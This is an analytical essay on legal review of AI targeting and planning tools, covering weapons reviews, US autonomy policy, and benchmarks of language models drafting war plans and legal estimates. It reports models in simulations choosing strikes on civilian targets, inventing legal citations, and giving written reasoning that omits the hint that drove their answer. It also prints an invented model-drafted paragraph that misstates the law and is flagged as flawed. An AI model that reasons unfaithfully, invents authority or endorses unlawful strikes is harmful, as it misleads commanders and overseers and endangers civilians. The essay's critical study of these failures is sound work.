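Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapons review. A missile clearly needs one, but it is less clear whether software that ranks buildings does, and the treaty doesn't define any of the three terms.

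The argument for leaving software that lists targets out of Article 36 reviews is that it injures nobody. A person reads the list and decides to send an aircraft, whose bomb has already been reviewed. If informing an attack were enough to require review, Article 36 would also apply to maps, binoculars and weather forecasts. It is also odd to ask whether the law prohibits a list, because the legality of an attack depends on whether staff check the list, ignore it or misuse it.

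On the other side, "means or method of warfare" must cover something more than "weapon", and a headquarters that chooses its targets with software has arguably changed its method of fighting. In an earlier article on Article 36, Klonowska argued for including decision-support systems. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) also supports this view. It points out that supposedly non-critical functions, such as positioning or the user interface, can determine how well a weapon finds and engages targets, and concludes that reviewers must examine these functions together. The paper is mainly about robots and sets aside digital-only decision support, so applying its point here extends it. But the target list determines where a bomb goes, so a reviewer who examines only the bomb leaves out the harder part of the review.

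The case for including software in the review looks strong if it nominates or ranks targets, and weak if it displays a map. The comparison with binoculars fails for software that nominates or ranks targets, because binoculars don't suggest what to target.

State practice gives little guidance on which systems need legal review. Few states are known to have a formal review procedure, and those that do rarely publish results. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews quotes an Australian instruction that listed targeting devices among weapons. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal review of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, so a review can include software. But the instruction exempted software meant solely to get into an adversary's computers to collect data, and a state could use similar reasoning to exempt an intelligence tool that produces target lists.

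The newest American example, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, points towards lighter review, though only for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth asks lawyers to finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the required information, and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. If the Pentagon took the same approach elsewhere, a programme office would have an incentive to describe its targeting software as a sensor to avoid extensive review.

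The classification matters less than this argument might suggest, because the state needs the same information whether or not Article 36 applies. A commander can't tell how far a piece of software helps with the target verification that Article 57 requires without knowing how often the software is wrong. Article 36 adds a duty to gather this information before adoption. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own policy, and Kwik and Van Engers note that even a state with no duty to review may not use an inherently indiscriminate weapon.

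### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US rule people usually cite in this debate is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, from 2012. It makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention.

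The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected but may use software to identify, cue or prioritise targets for the operator. When the current version was issued in January 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that autonomous weapon systems are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

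So the directive does not cover the division's system as long as the system only shows a list to a staff. The directive may well apply once someone connects the list to a weapon that engages what the software has flagged. A reviewer should ask what the output is and where it goes.

On 5 June 2026, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

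There was no public sign of a new version of the directive by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous systems without mentioning one. The 2023 version is presumably still in force. But the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, so anyone relying on the directive should first check the department's list of issuances.

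### Whether opacity alone can break the law

Kwik and Van Engers argue that a weapon can be too opaque to use lawfully. Their argument has five premises.

1. Armed forces want AI for complicated, changing and hostile surroundings. Programmers cannot write rules for every situation there, so developers turn to machine learning, which tends to be harder to interpret.
2. Before adopting a weapon, a state must know that it can distinguish military from civilian targets. Operators must be able to predict its behaviour, and a weapon is not adequately controllable if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform in an unforeseeable way.
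3. Opacity makes this knowledge hard to get. Testers cannot list every situation in which a complex model might fail, and engineers cannot correct a weakness that they cannot interpret.
4. Commanders must also foresee the effects of each attack to judge proportionality and take precautions. They can do neither well without knowing how crowds or enemy deception affect the weapon.
5. After a violation, the state must prevent a repetition and hold people responsible. An opaque model hides the cause, and its users can claim that they could not have foreseen the result.

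They conclude from these that a state using a fully opaque weapon, with no interpretability at all, may be unable to meet its obligations, though they say only that "an argument could be made" for this. They also accept that no rule bans opaque AI as such, and that the law has never demanded perfect accuracy.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, which treat two kinds of knowledge as one. Engineers might be unable to trace how a model reaches its outputs and still know, from thousands of trials, how often it goes wrong in fog. Kwik and Van Engers partly concede this. They think it unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse an algorithm in the field, and suggest that understanding how inputs affect behaviour would probably be enough. On premise 5, they also accept that a state that can't find the cause of an error can withdraw the weapon. That prevents a repetition but does nothing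 for accountability, where their argument is strongest.

Their best evidence is a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators later identified poor attention to the system's weaknesses during design as a main cause. Because nobody had looked for these weaknesses, the operators did not know to guard against them.

Wood agrees that explanations help the engineers who design a system and the troubleshooters who repair it, but thinks they do much less for the people who operate it. Nobody will read an explanation during the mission if the weapon operates unwatched. Even when someone is watching, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a long one takes longer to read than combat allows.

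An explanation can also mislead. Wood borrows an example in which software drew heatmaps over a photograph of a dog to show which parts of the image counted as evidence for each of two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The two heatmaps looked almost the same.

Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and then rotate lightly trained operators through one system after another. He thinks users need to be able to predict a system's behavior, as handlers of military dogs do. A handler can't read the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it will behave and when it won't. Wood assumes that the armed forces act in good faith, set their systems to avoid false positives, and do not let the systems learn in the field.

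The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wood, like Kwik and Van Engers, wants engineers to have explanations during development and expects little from explanations during combat. They differ over a system that its handlers can predict but its engineers can't interpret. Wood could accept it, while Kwik and Van Engers would doubt that the state could meet all its duties.

The comparison with dogs doesn't apply well to a planning staff. A handler usually sees what the dog does and quickly learns whether it was right, but a staff that bombs a suspected weapons store may wait weeks to learn what was inside. Klonowska makes the same point about AI targeting generally in the University of Amsterdam interview. Wood also wants dedicated handlers for individual systems or small groups of them, which is hard to arrange for a platform as widely used as Maven.

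For the building near the clinic, a reviewer following Kwik and Van Engers would have asked whether the tests included buildings with lorry traffic beside medical facilities. If they didn't, nobody could say how often the software mistakes a clinic's storeroom for a weapons store, and the reviewer should have limited its use to open country. The missing tests don't make a strike on the building unlawful, because the staff can still fly another drone pass and decide based on what it shows. A robot that attacks based on its own label gives them no chance to check. An argument about weapons therefore applies less strongly to decision-support software, unless the staff acts without checking.

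Wood would want an intelligence officer with months of experience who has noticed, for example, that the software gives too much weight to lorries. The division doesn't appear to have such an officer, so the system falls short on both arguments.

Wood also underrates one use of an explanation. The adviser is trying to establish a fact about one building and does not need to predict what the software will do. An explanation would help her if it gave details she could check, such as the lorries' arrival times. A reviewer could reasonably ask the supplier to display these details and leave the heatmaps to the engineers.

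### When updates outrun the tests

A review examines one version of a system, but the version in use may change every few weeks. Klonowska calls this continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of AI models "tinkering". Engineers work with commanders to adapt the interface, the data and the models to what a unit needs. She told the University of Amsterdam that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately, and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* adds that the promise of gradual improvement can hide a system's inherent shortcomings.

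This is a qualitative finding. The university has embargoed the full thesis until March 2028, so outsiders can't see how many practitioners described the problem or which systems they meant. But some simple statistics make the finding easy to believe.

Suppose testers run an updated model on 60 new scenes and find no errors. They can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent, because the upper limit after an error-free test is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the model must make no errors on about 300 scenes, each with a known right answer and typical of what the unit will meet. A team that updates its model every week would need about 300 new scenes every week. If it keeps reusing the old ones, the developers may gradually fit the model to the test.

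A full review of every update is therefore impractical. Hegseth's counter-drone memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That is a sensible rule as far as it goes, but everything depends on the word "material", and if Klonowska is right, the size of a change to the code is a bad guide to its effects. It would be better to rerun a fixed set of scenes after every update and look at which outputs have moved. The state should order a fresh review when:

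- developers retrain or replace the model, or change the score at which it flags a target;
- the system gains or loses a source of data;
- a unit wants to use it in a new kind of place, against a new kind of target, or with less human involvement;
- someone connects its output to a weapon or to another system;
- the rerun changes more labels than the reviewer allowed for, or users report a serious error.

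Reviewing a system before adoption is not enough if nobody monitors it after delivery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

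The survey was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the respondents were the people responsible for the answers. The office that manages education on the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Ethical guidance and legal guidance

The reviewer will find plenty of official writing about responsible AI but little about how to apply the law to it. Sari and Evans make this criticism of the United Kingdom, where they find legal guidance thin compared with ethical guidance. The main ethical document is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It sets out how defence teams should put the ministry's five ethical principles into practice. One of these is "understanding", which means that the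 relevant people should appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

A project team could satisfy that principle by training users, documenting the system's limits and recording that some risk remains, yet still leave a legal adviser unsure how to treat the system's output. She has to decide whether a flag from this system, with this error rate, in this town, helps at all to verify a target under Article 57, and what else the staff must do first. Legal guidance would explain how to approach that question, perhaps with worked examples.

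The revised US targeting doctrine has a similar gap. NDTV reports that it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon's responsible AI principles come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the GAO review said was different from a binding instruction.

### What the contract has to allow

A state can review only what its supplier lets it see, so it should negotiate access before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract should give the state access to test results and a description of the training data, and the right to run its own scenes through the model. It should also require notice before each update and let the state refuse an update or go back to the previous version. Without these last two terms, the supplier could make the review out of date by updating the model.

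The Pentagon already has similar requirements for AI used to write software, under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, AI services for proprietary work must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use, and software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The rules don't govern decision-support systems, but it would be strange not to require a version history for AI that nominates targets too.

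Contracts also have to settle what the customer may use a model for. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of its Claude models in targeting operations. In Klonowska's view, the dispute showed that AI companies were unclear about how the government would use their systems and what guardrails it was imposing. A supplier that doesn't know the intended use can't have tested for it, so the ambiguity harms the review as well as the business relationship.

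NSPM-11 addresses a different worry, that a supplier might switch a system off during a war. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it as requiring contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, but if a supplier discovers that its latest update labels clinics as weapons stores, the safest response may be to disable the feature at once. The contract should oblige the supplier to report such a fault immediately, and it should name an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

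### What states have promised each other

International commitments on explainability are general and not binding. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which more than 50 states have endorsed, covers roughly what a reviewer would look for anyway. It calls for methods, data and documentation that the relevant defence personnel can understand and audit. It also calls for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and monitoring of systems that keep updating.

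The *Blueprint for Action*, which about 60 states supported at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, says that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, and that states should keep working to improve explainability and traceability. The division's staff cannot understand, explain or trace the figure of 87. A legal adviser whose government supported the Blueprint could fairly point this out, although the text does not give her a veto.

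UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but it set no standard for explainability. The long-running UN talks in Geneva deal with lethal autonomous weapons, so they do not cover most decision-support software. The eleven guiding principles those talks produced in 2019 repeat the duty to review new weapons but do not mention explainability.

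### A review checklist

A reviewer can approve a system with conditions instead of approving or rejecting it outright. Kwik and Van Engers recommend this, with short instructions on where and how commanders may not use the system. For the building near the clinic, the instruction "not within 200 metres of a medical facility without a second source" would have been more useful than any explanation of the score.

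| What to establish | What a usable answer looks like | Evidence for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A named task, setting and user, with excluded uses | Klonowska's interview, and the legal argument that reliability depends on the setting |
| Training data | Places, objects and civilian sites included, and how the labellers knew the truth | Mostly expert argument |
| Error rates | Separate rates for each setting, with an estimate of how common real targets are | Strong: it follows from the arithmetic |
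| Meaning of a score | The share of outputs with that score that proved right in tests | Strong in logic; little public data on military systems |
| Omissions | A list of what the screen, the data and the cut-off leave out | Plausible; the military experiments did not measure it |
| Explanations | Full detail for engineers, checkable facts for users | Mixed experiments; Wood and Kwik and Van Engers agree on the engineers |
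| Known weaknesses | Written limits that reach the operators | One well-studied case, the Patriot shootdowns |
| Updates | A fixed test after each change, and agreed triggers for a new review | Klonowska's interviews, plus the statistics of small tests |
| Monitoring | A named person with the time and authority to do it | The GAO's survey of ten projects |
| Supplier terms | Access, notice of updates, the right to refuse them, and an emergency shutdown | A precedent in Pentagon software rules; no study of results |

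## Plans and legal advice drafted by language models

Planning staffs now use language models to draft courses of action, and legal advisers can use the same models to draft the legal estimate. A model that passes every test before adoption can still write a bad plan, because the plan depends on the request and the material supplied with it.

### How a plan loses its legal limits

A staff officer who wants courses of action from a language model gives it the mission, the commander's guidance and what the staff knows about the forces on both sides. The model writes several plans that fit this material and the request. The model may then compare the plans against set criteria, or a simulation may play out each one and score it. A summary of the best few, often written by the model, then goes to the commander.

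A request to a language model can omit a legal limit. Suppose the operations officer asks for three ways to stop rockets from hitting the river crossing, and pastes in the order from higher headquarters without its legal annex. Under the annex, only the corps commander may approve a strike near a medical facility. The model drafts its plans without access to that rule, and they read as smoothly as they would if the annex had been included.

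The scoring can also leave out the limit, because developers find it easier to score what a computer can count. Gallitelli, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns planners against relying on such numbers. He recalls the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors measured progress by body count.

Adding a legal criterion to the score does not necessarily solve the problem. In this invented example, a model gives each of three plans for the building near the clinic a score out of 10. Speed counts for 50 per cent of the total, the safety of the division's own troops for 30 and economy for 20. The last column adds a legal score, which counts for 20 per cent of a new total.

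| Plan | Speed | Own troops | Economy | Total | Legal score | Total with legal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike tonight | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8.1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Watch for another day | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Take another route | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 10 | 5.8 |

The strike still comes first with a legal score of 1, because its speed makes up for that score. The law does not excuse an unlawful attack for being fast, so the staff should remove plans that the adviser finds unlawful before scoring the rest, and mark the ones she has not checked.

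Summaries can also drop conditions. A model given one line for each plan can easily shorten "Strike tonight if a drone pass shows no patients outside" to "strike tonight".

The number of plans makes these problems harder to catch. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second of three planning experiments in 2025, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A lawyer spending one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. Executive Gov reports that the software ranked its recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, so in practice that ranking would determine which ones a lawyer saw.

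Some designs leave out the legal check. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose software to automate the planning phase for South Korea's armed forces. The four parts of their outline are mission analysis and the development, analysis and choice of a plan. The outline mentions constraints under mission analysis, but no part includes a legal check. In the U.S. Army's process, the legal adviser contributes to all four parts.

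### Whether "viable" meant lawful in the Air Force trials

In its DASH experiments, the Air Force gave software companies a week or two to build planning tools, then compared the tools with military personnel. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first experiment. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) covers the third.

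| Experiment | Comparison | Main published result | Law in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Battle managers alone, then in a similar scenario with the tools | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, about as many errors | Rules of engagement limited the output, and the tools had to work out which actions were "permissible" |
| DASH 2 | Human staff against the tools | Three plans in about 16 minutes against ten in about eight seconds | None |
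| DASH 3 | US, Canadian and British operators against the tools | 48% of human plans "viable and tactically valid", against 97% for the best tool | None among the factors listed, which were risk, fuel, time, force packaging and routes |

In DASH 1, "valid" probably covered the rules of engagement, but a strike can comply with those rules and still be unlawful because it is disproportionate in the circumstances. The published accounts of DASH 3 don't define "viable" or report that a lawyer scored any plans. Some of its problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship, hardly involved the law on attacks. A legal adviser who hears that a tool's plans are 97 per cent viable should ask who scored them and whether a plan could fail for being unlawful.

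The comparison also favours the AI tools because the 97 per cent comes from the best of several tools, while the human figure describes typical performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the colonel who led the work says that the scenario deliberately took operators outside their normal training. The winning company had also reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The colonel says that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that troops can execute.

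DASH 2 produced the most useful warning for lawyers. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if people also made mistakes. An experienced operator has a fair chance of spotting the wrong sensor, but a plan that relies on last week's no-strike list looks just as sound, and the person who would notice that error may not be present.

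### Staffs that worked with a model

The US Army War College provides less data, but its evidence is closer to how a staff behaves. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game on 18 July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran the GPT-4o model. The tool's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised the plan was flawed about 30 minutes into play, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

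The team discovered the flaw because a plan that ignores resource limits soon causes problems in a war game. Ignoring the law causes problems in the game only if someone is playing the lawyer, so a team that used the same tool to plan a strike near a hospital might have finished the game without learning that anything was wrong.

In a crisis exercise on 1 July, student strategists used the AI tool Donovan while working out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. The students left it out of their proposals, and the tool never prompted them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that these models can't reason beyond known patterns. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one exercise with a model that is now old, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. But it is plausible that a staff that forgets to mention a relevant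 fact, such as the presence of a clinic, shouldn't count on the model to raise it.

Planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models in real campaign planning, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System. One of the planners, Denzel, describes the results in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026). The models quickly produced coherent, balanced drafts in which nobody had decided what mattered most, and Denzel has seen staffs treat such drafts as if they were decisions. He recommends generating several competing versions and showing the commander where each one fails. A legal adviser could then ask, for each version, which facts would have to be true for it to be lawful.

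### The Red Lines benchmark

None of these trials counted unlawful choices, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did, using simulations. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed countries in an air conflict, all run by the same language model. In each turn, a country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, from diplomatic messages to strikes. Another model, prompted to act as a referee, then summarised what had happened before the next turn.

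Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a railway station. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value, the average number of casualties in three real attacks from the past ten years. A strike on a supply-route bridge counted as 5 casualties, one on a railway station as 30 and one on a hospital as 210.

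He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 30 simulations each. The simulations were split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He measured the number of civilian strikes per simulation, the number of dual-use strikes, the average casualty value of those strikes, and the highest casualty value in each simulation. The table gives the main results, and its last two rows show the average casualty value early and late in the conflict.

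| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models chose targets that the principle of distinction protects from attack. Because the casualty values were fixed, the rise over time means that the models shifted to targets where more civilians would die. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed from each other by a statistically significant amount in the number of strikes on civilian targets. The models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets, many of which could be lawful in a real war. The region made little difference on most measures.

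Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal risk. The ranking of the models supports this better than the absolute numbers do. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions. If they used them all, even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A longer simulation would contain more breaches simply because it offered more chances.

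He also lists limits of his own study. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The casualty values rest on a handful of cases, and each model was run only 30 times. The study had no human comparison, so it is unclear how often officers would have chosen the same targets. The models also played governments, whereas a planning staff would ask a model to draft options for people to review. A proposed strike on a hospital would probably alarm a reviewer, but the dual-use strikes, about 15 or more per simulation, would each need careful legal work.

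### Tests on 2026 models

Newer models do better on the law when given a legal problem. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removing names and places. The scenarios included problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. In January and February 2026 they asked nine models for a plan and scored the share of legal constraints that each respected. Military law experts wrote the scoring checklists, and three language models applied them.

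Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three large models with openly available weights scored between 75.6 and 82.2. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5, and compressing one of them to save memory reduced its score from 31.0 to 7.5. These low scores matter to a forward headquarters that loses its connection and has to use whatever model runs locally. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

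With a score of 92 per cent, about a third of plans that had to respect five such constraints would break at least one, if the failures were independent. The three judges were also among the nine models tested. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, took the top two places, and the third, DeepSeek-V3.2, came first among the large open models. They may be good at the task, but they may also have favoured answers like their own.

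*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to a staff's daily work. It tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, which comes before anyone proposes a plan. Each of the ten fictional crises came with ten to twelve documents, including legal annexes. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Another model graded the briefs, and experienced planners checked a sample of the grades.

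The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in one document but 33 per cent for points the planner had to infer. At least 60 per cent of failures were omissions. Models did best on constraints and restraints, the category closest to a lawyer's work, at 72 per cent. They did worst on identifying what information the commander would need for later decisions, at 31 per cent.

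A current model will copy most written limits into its brief, though it misses more than a quarter of what the experts wanted in that category. It is much less likely to identify the need to find out whether the clinic's patients can leave before nightfall. The benchmark has no separate score for legal points and no human briefs for comparison, so it can't show whether a tired staff would do better. Most of its creators work for Scale AI, which sells planning software. They would have had more reason to publish high scores than low ones, which makes the poor results somewhat more believable.

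### Tools for legal advisers

Armed forces have published little about language models built for their lawyers, but general-purpose models are already on the networks where many of those lawyers work. A judge advocate could ask one to summarise the rules of engagement, compare two versions of an order, or draft the legal estimate. A model used alone writes from the patterns it learned in training. A *retrieval* tool first searches a chosen library, such as treaties, the national law of war manual and current orders, then drafts an answer with links to the passages it found.

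The first argument for these tools is that there are too few military lawyers. Software that produced a first draft in a minute could free a brigade's only targeting lawyer to question the intelligence behind a target. It could also give some legal help to a small headquarters with no lawyer, or to a partner force with few law books in its own language.

The best evidence that drafting tools save time comes from civilian law. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six tasks with a retrieval tool, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools made the students substantially more productive on most tasks and generally improved the quality of their work. Students who used o1-preview also produced more invented material, while those with the retrieval tool produced about as much as students without AI.

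In military drafting, unlike in a student assignment, the facts may be secret or wrong, and the reader may act on the answer that night. The argument that language models widen access to legal advice also has a weakness, because a headquarters without a lawyer gains the most from a draft but has nobody who can check it.

### Invented and misapplied authority

A language model produces citations the same way it produces any other text, so it can write a plausible reference to a rule or case that doesn't exist. Many such references have appeared in civilian courts. In June 2025 the High Court in London criticised a lawyer whose filings in a claim against Qatar National Bank contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. He had relied on research his client had done with AI tools.

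Retrieval reduces this problem but does not end it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested civilian legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal databases. The tools gave false answers, or answers that their cited sources did not support, to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Unsupported answers are more dangerous in a planning staff, because a lawyer who checks only that the source exists will miss the error. The tests date from 2024, and newer tools may well do better.

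*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. The models, mostly older or smaller ones, had average accuracies of 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The best result still means roughly 24 wrong answers, even though each correct answer came directly from a short official text.

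Two of the published sample questions involve different proportionality rules that a model could easily confuse. One rule applies to attacks, and the other limits the nature, duration and scope of force that a unit uses in self-defence. A draft that applied the self-defence rule to a planned strike could quote an official document correctly and still misstate the law on the attack.

### Confident answers to open questions

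Some questions in international humanitarian law have no settled answer, and a good lawyer tells the commander so. Models tend to answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this partly to tests that give points for a lucky guess and none for admitting doubt. Their argument is about language models in general, but it fits military testing well. In their benchmark, Johns and colleagues count every refusal to choose an option as a failure, and they removed questions on which their human reviewers disagreed. A model could therefore score 100 per cent without having to recognise an open question.

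Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested for one kind of overconfidence. Their experts listed mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating a moderately confident judgement about who carried out an attack as a confirmed fact. Models made 28 per cent of the most serious mistakes on the list. That figure covers planning errors of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to how often a legal draft would overstate a rule.

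In one of their scenarios, a fictional US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast without approval from the UN Security Council. The planning documents describe the operation as protecting civilians "under customary international law", but few states accept that customary law allows such an intervention. A model that repeated the phrase would reproduce its source accurately but present a contested legal claim to the commander as settled.

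### Reasons that did not drive the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used general questions to test whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model switched to A, the hint had evidently influenced it, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

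In a headquarters, the commander's preference can act as the hint. If an officer writes in the request that the commander wants to strike tonight, the model might conclude that the strike is lawful and cite the lorry traffic as its reason, without mentioning the commander. Both 2025 models are now old, and the experiment did not involve law, but an adviser has no reason to assume, without testing, that a newer model is free of the problem.

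In 2026, Li and colleagues measured how often nine models named the legal constraints that applied and how often their plans respected them. Every model respected a larger share of the constraints than it named. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, respected 88.5 per cent and named 84.1 per cent. Some plans therefore seem to have been lawful for reasons that the model never gave, perhaps by luck. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that asking models to reason before answering reduces violations. Written reasoning may well improve a plan without being a reliable record of why the model chose it.

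Unexplained outputs cause even more trouble when a government is deciding whether to go to war. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2019) ask how a state could justify self-defence on a prediction it cannot explain. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many states also claim a right to act against an imminent one. A state acting in self-defence must report its measures to the Security Council. Suppose a model predicts an attack within two days, and nobody can explain the prediction. The government could treat it as a tip and look for evidence that other states would recognise, such as troops moving to the border or fuel arriving at airfields. If it found none and struck anyway, it could offer the Council little justification beyond the model's earlier correct predictions.

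### A flawed paragraph in a legal estimate

With three hours left before the targeting working group meets, the division's legal adviser asks a language model on the classified network to draft a paragraph supporting a strike on the building near the clinic. She gives it the target screen, with the score of 87, the photograph and the note about lorries, and a short description of the decision-support system. The model returns this invented paragraph:

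> The building is a military objective under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. Under Article 57(6), a confidence score above 80 per cent is sufficient verification, and the system's score is 87 per cent. Lorry traffic and intercepted calls confirm that the enemy stores rockets there. The clinic has lost its special protection under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention because it stands 60 metres from a military objective. Any later loss of the clinic's electricity is an indirect effect and legally irrelevant. The strike is lawful.

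The invented citation is the easiest fault to find, because the adviser can open the Protocol and see that Article 57 ends at paragraph 5. No article in the Protocol sets a percentage for verification, so she can't fix the sentence by citing a different provision.

Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention does exist, so she has to read it. A civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and only after a warning goes unheeded. Being near a military objective isn't such an act, even though Article 18 recommends placing hospitals far from military objectives.

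She checks the facts by underlining each one and looking for it in the material she supplied. She finds the lorries but not the intercepted calls, because the target screen showed none and she has no clearance to read them. The model seems to have taken the calls from the system description, which mentions intercepts as one of the system's sources. She asks the intelligence officer whether any call refers to this building.

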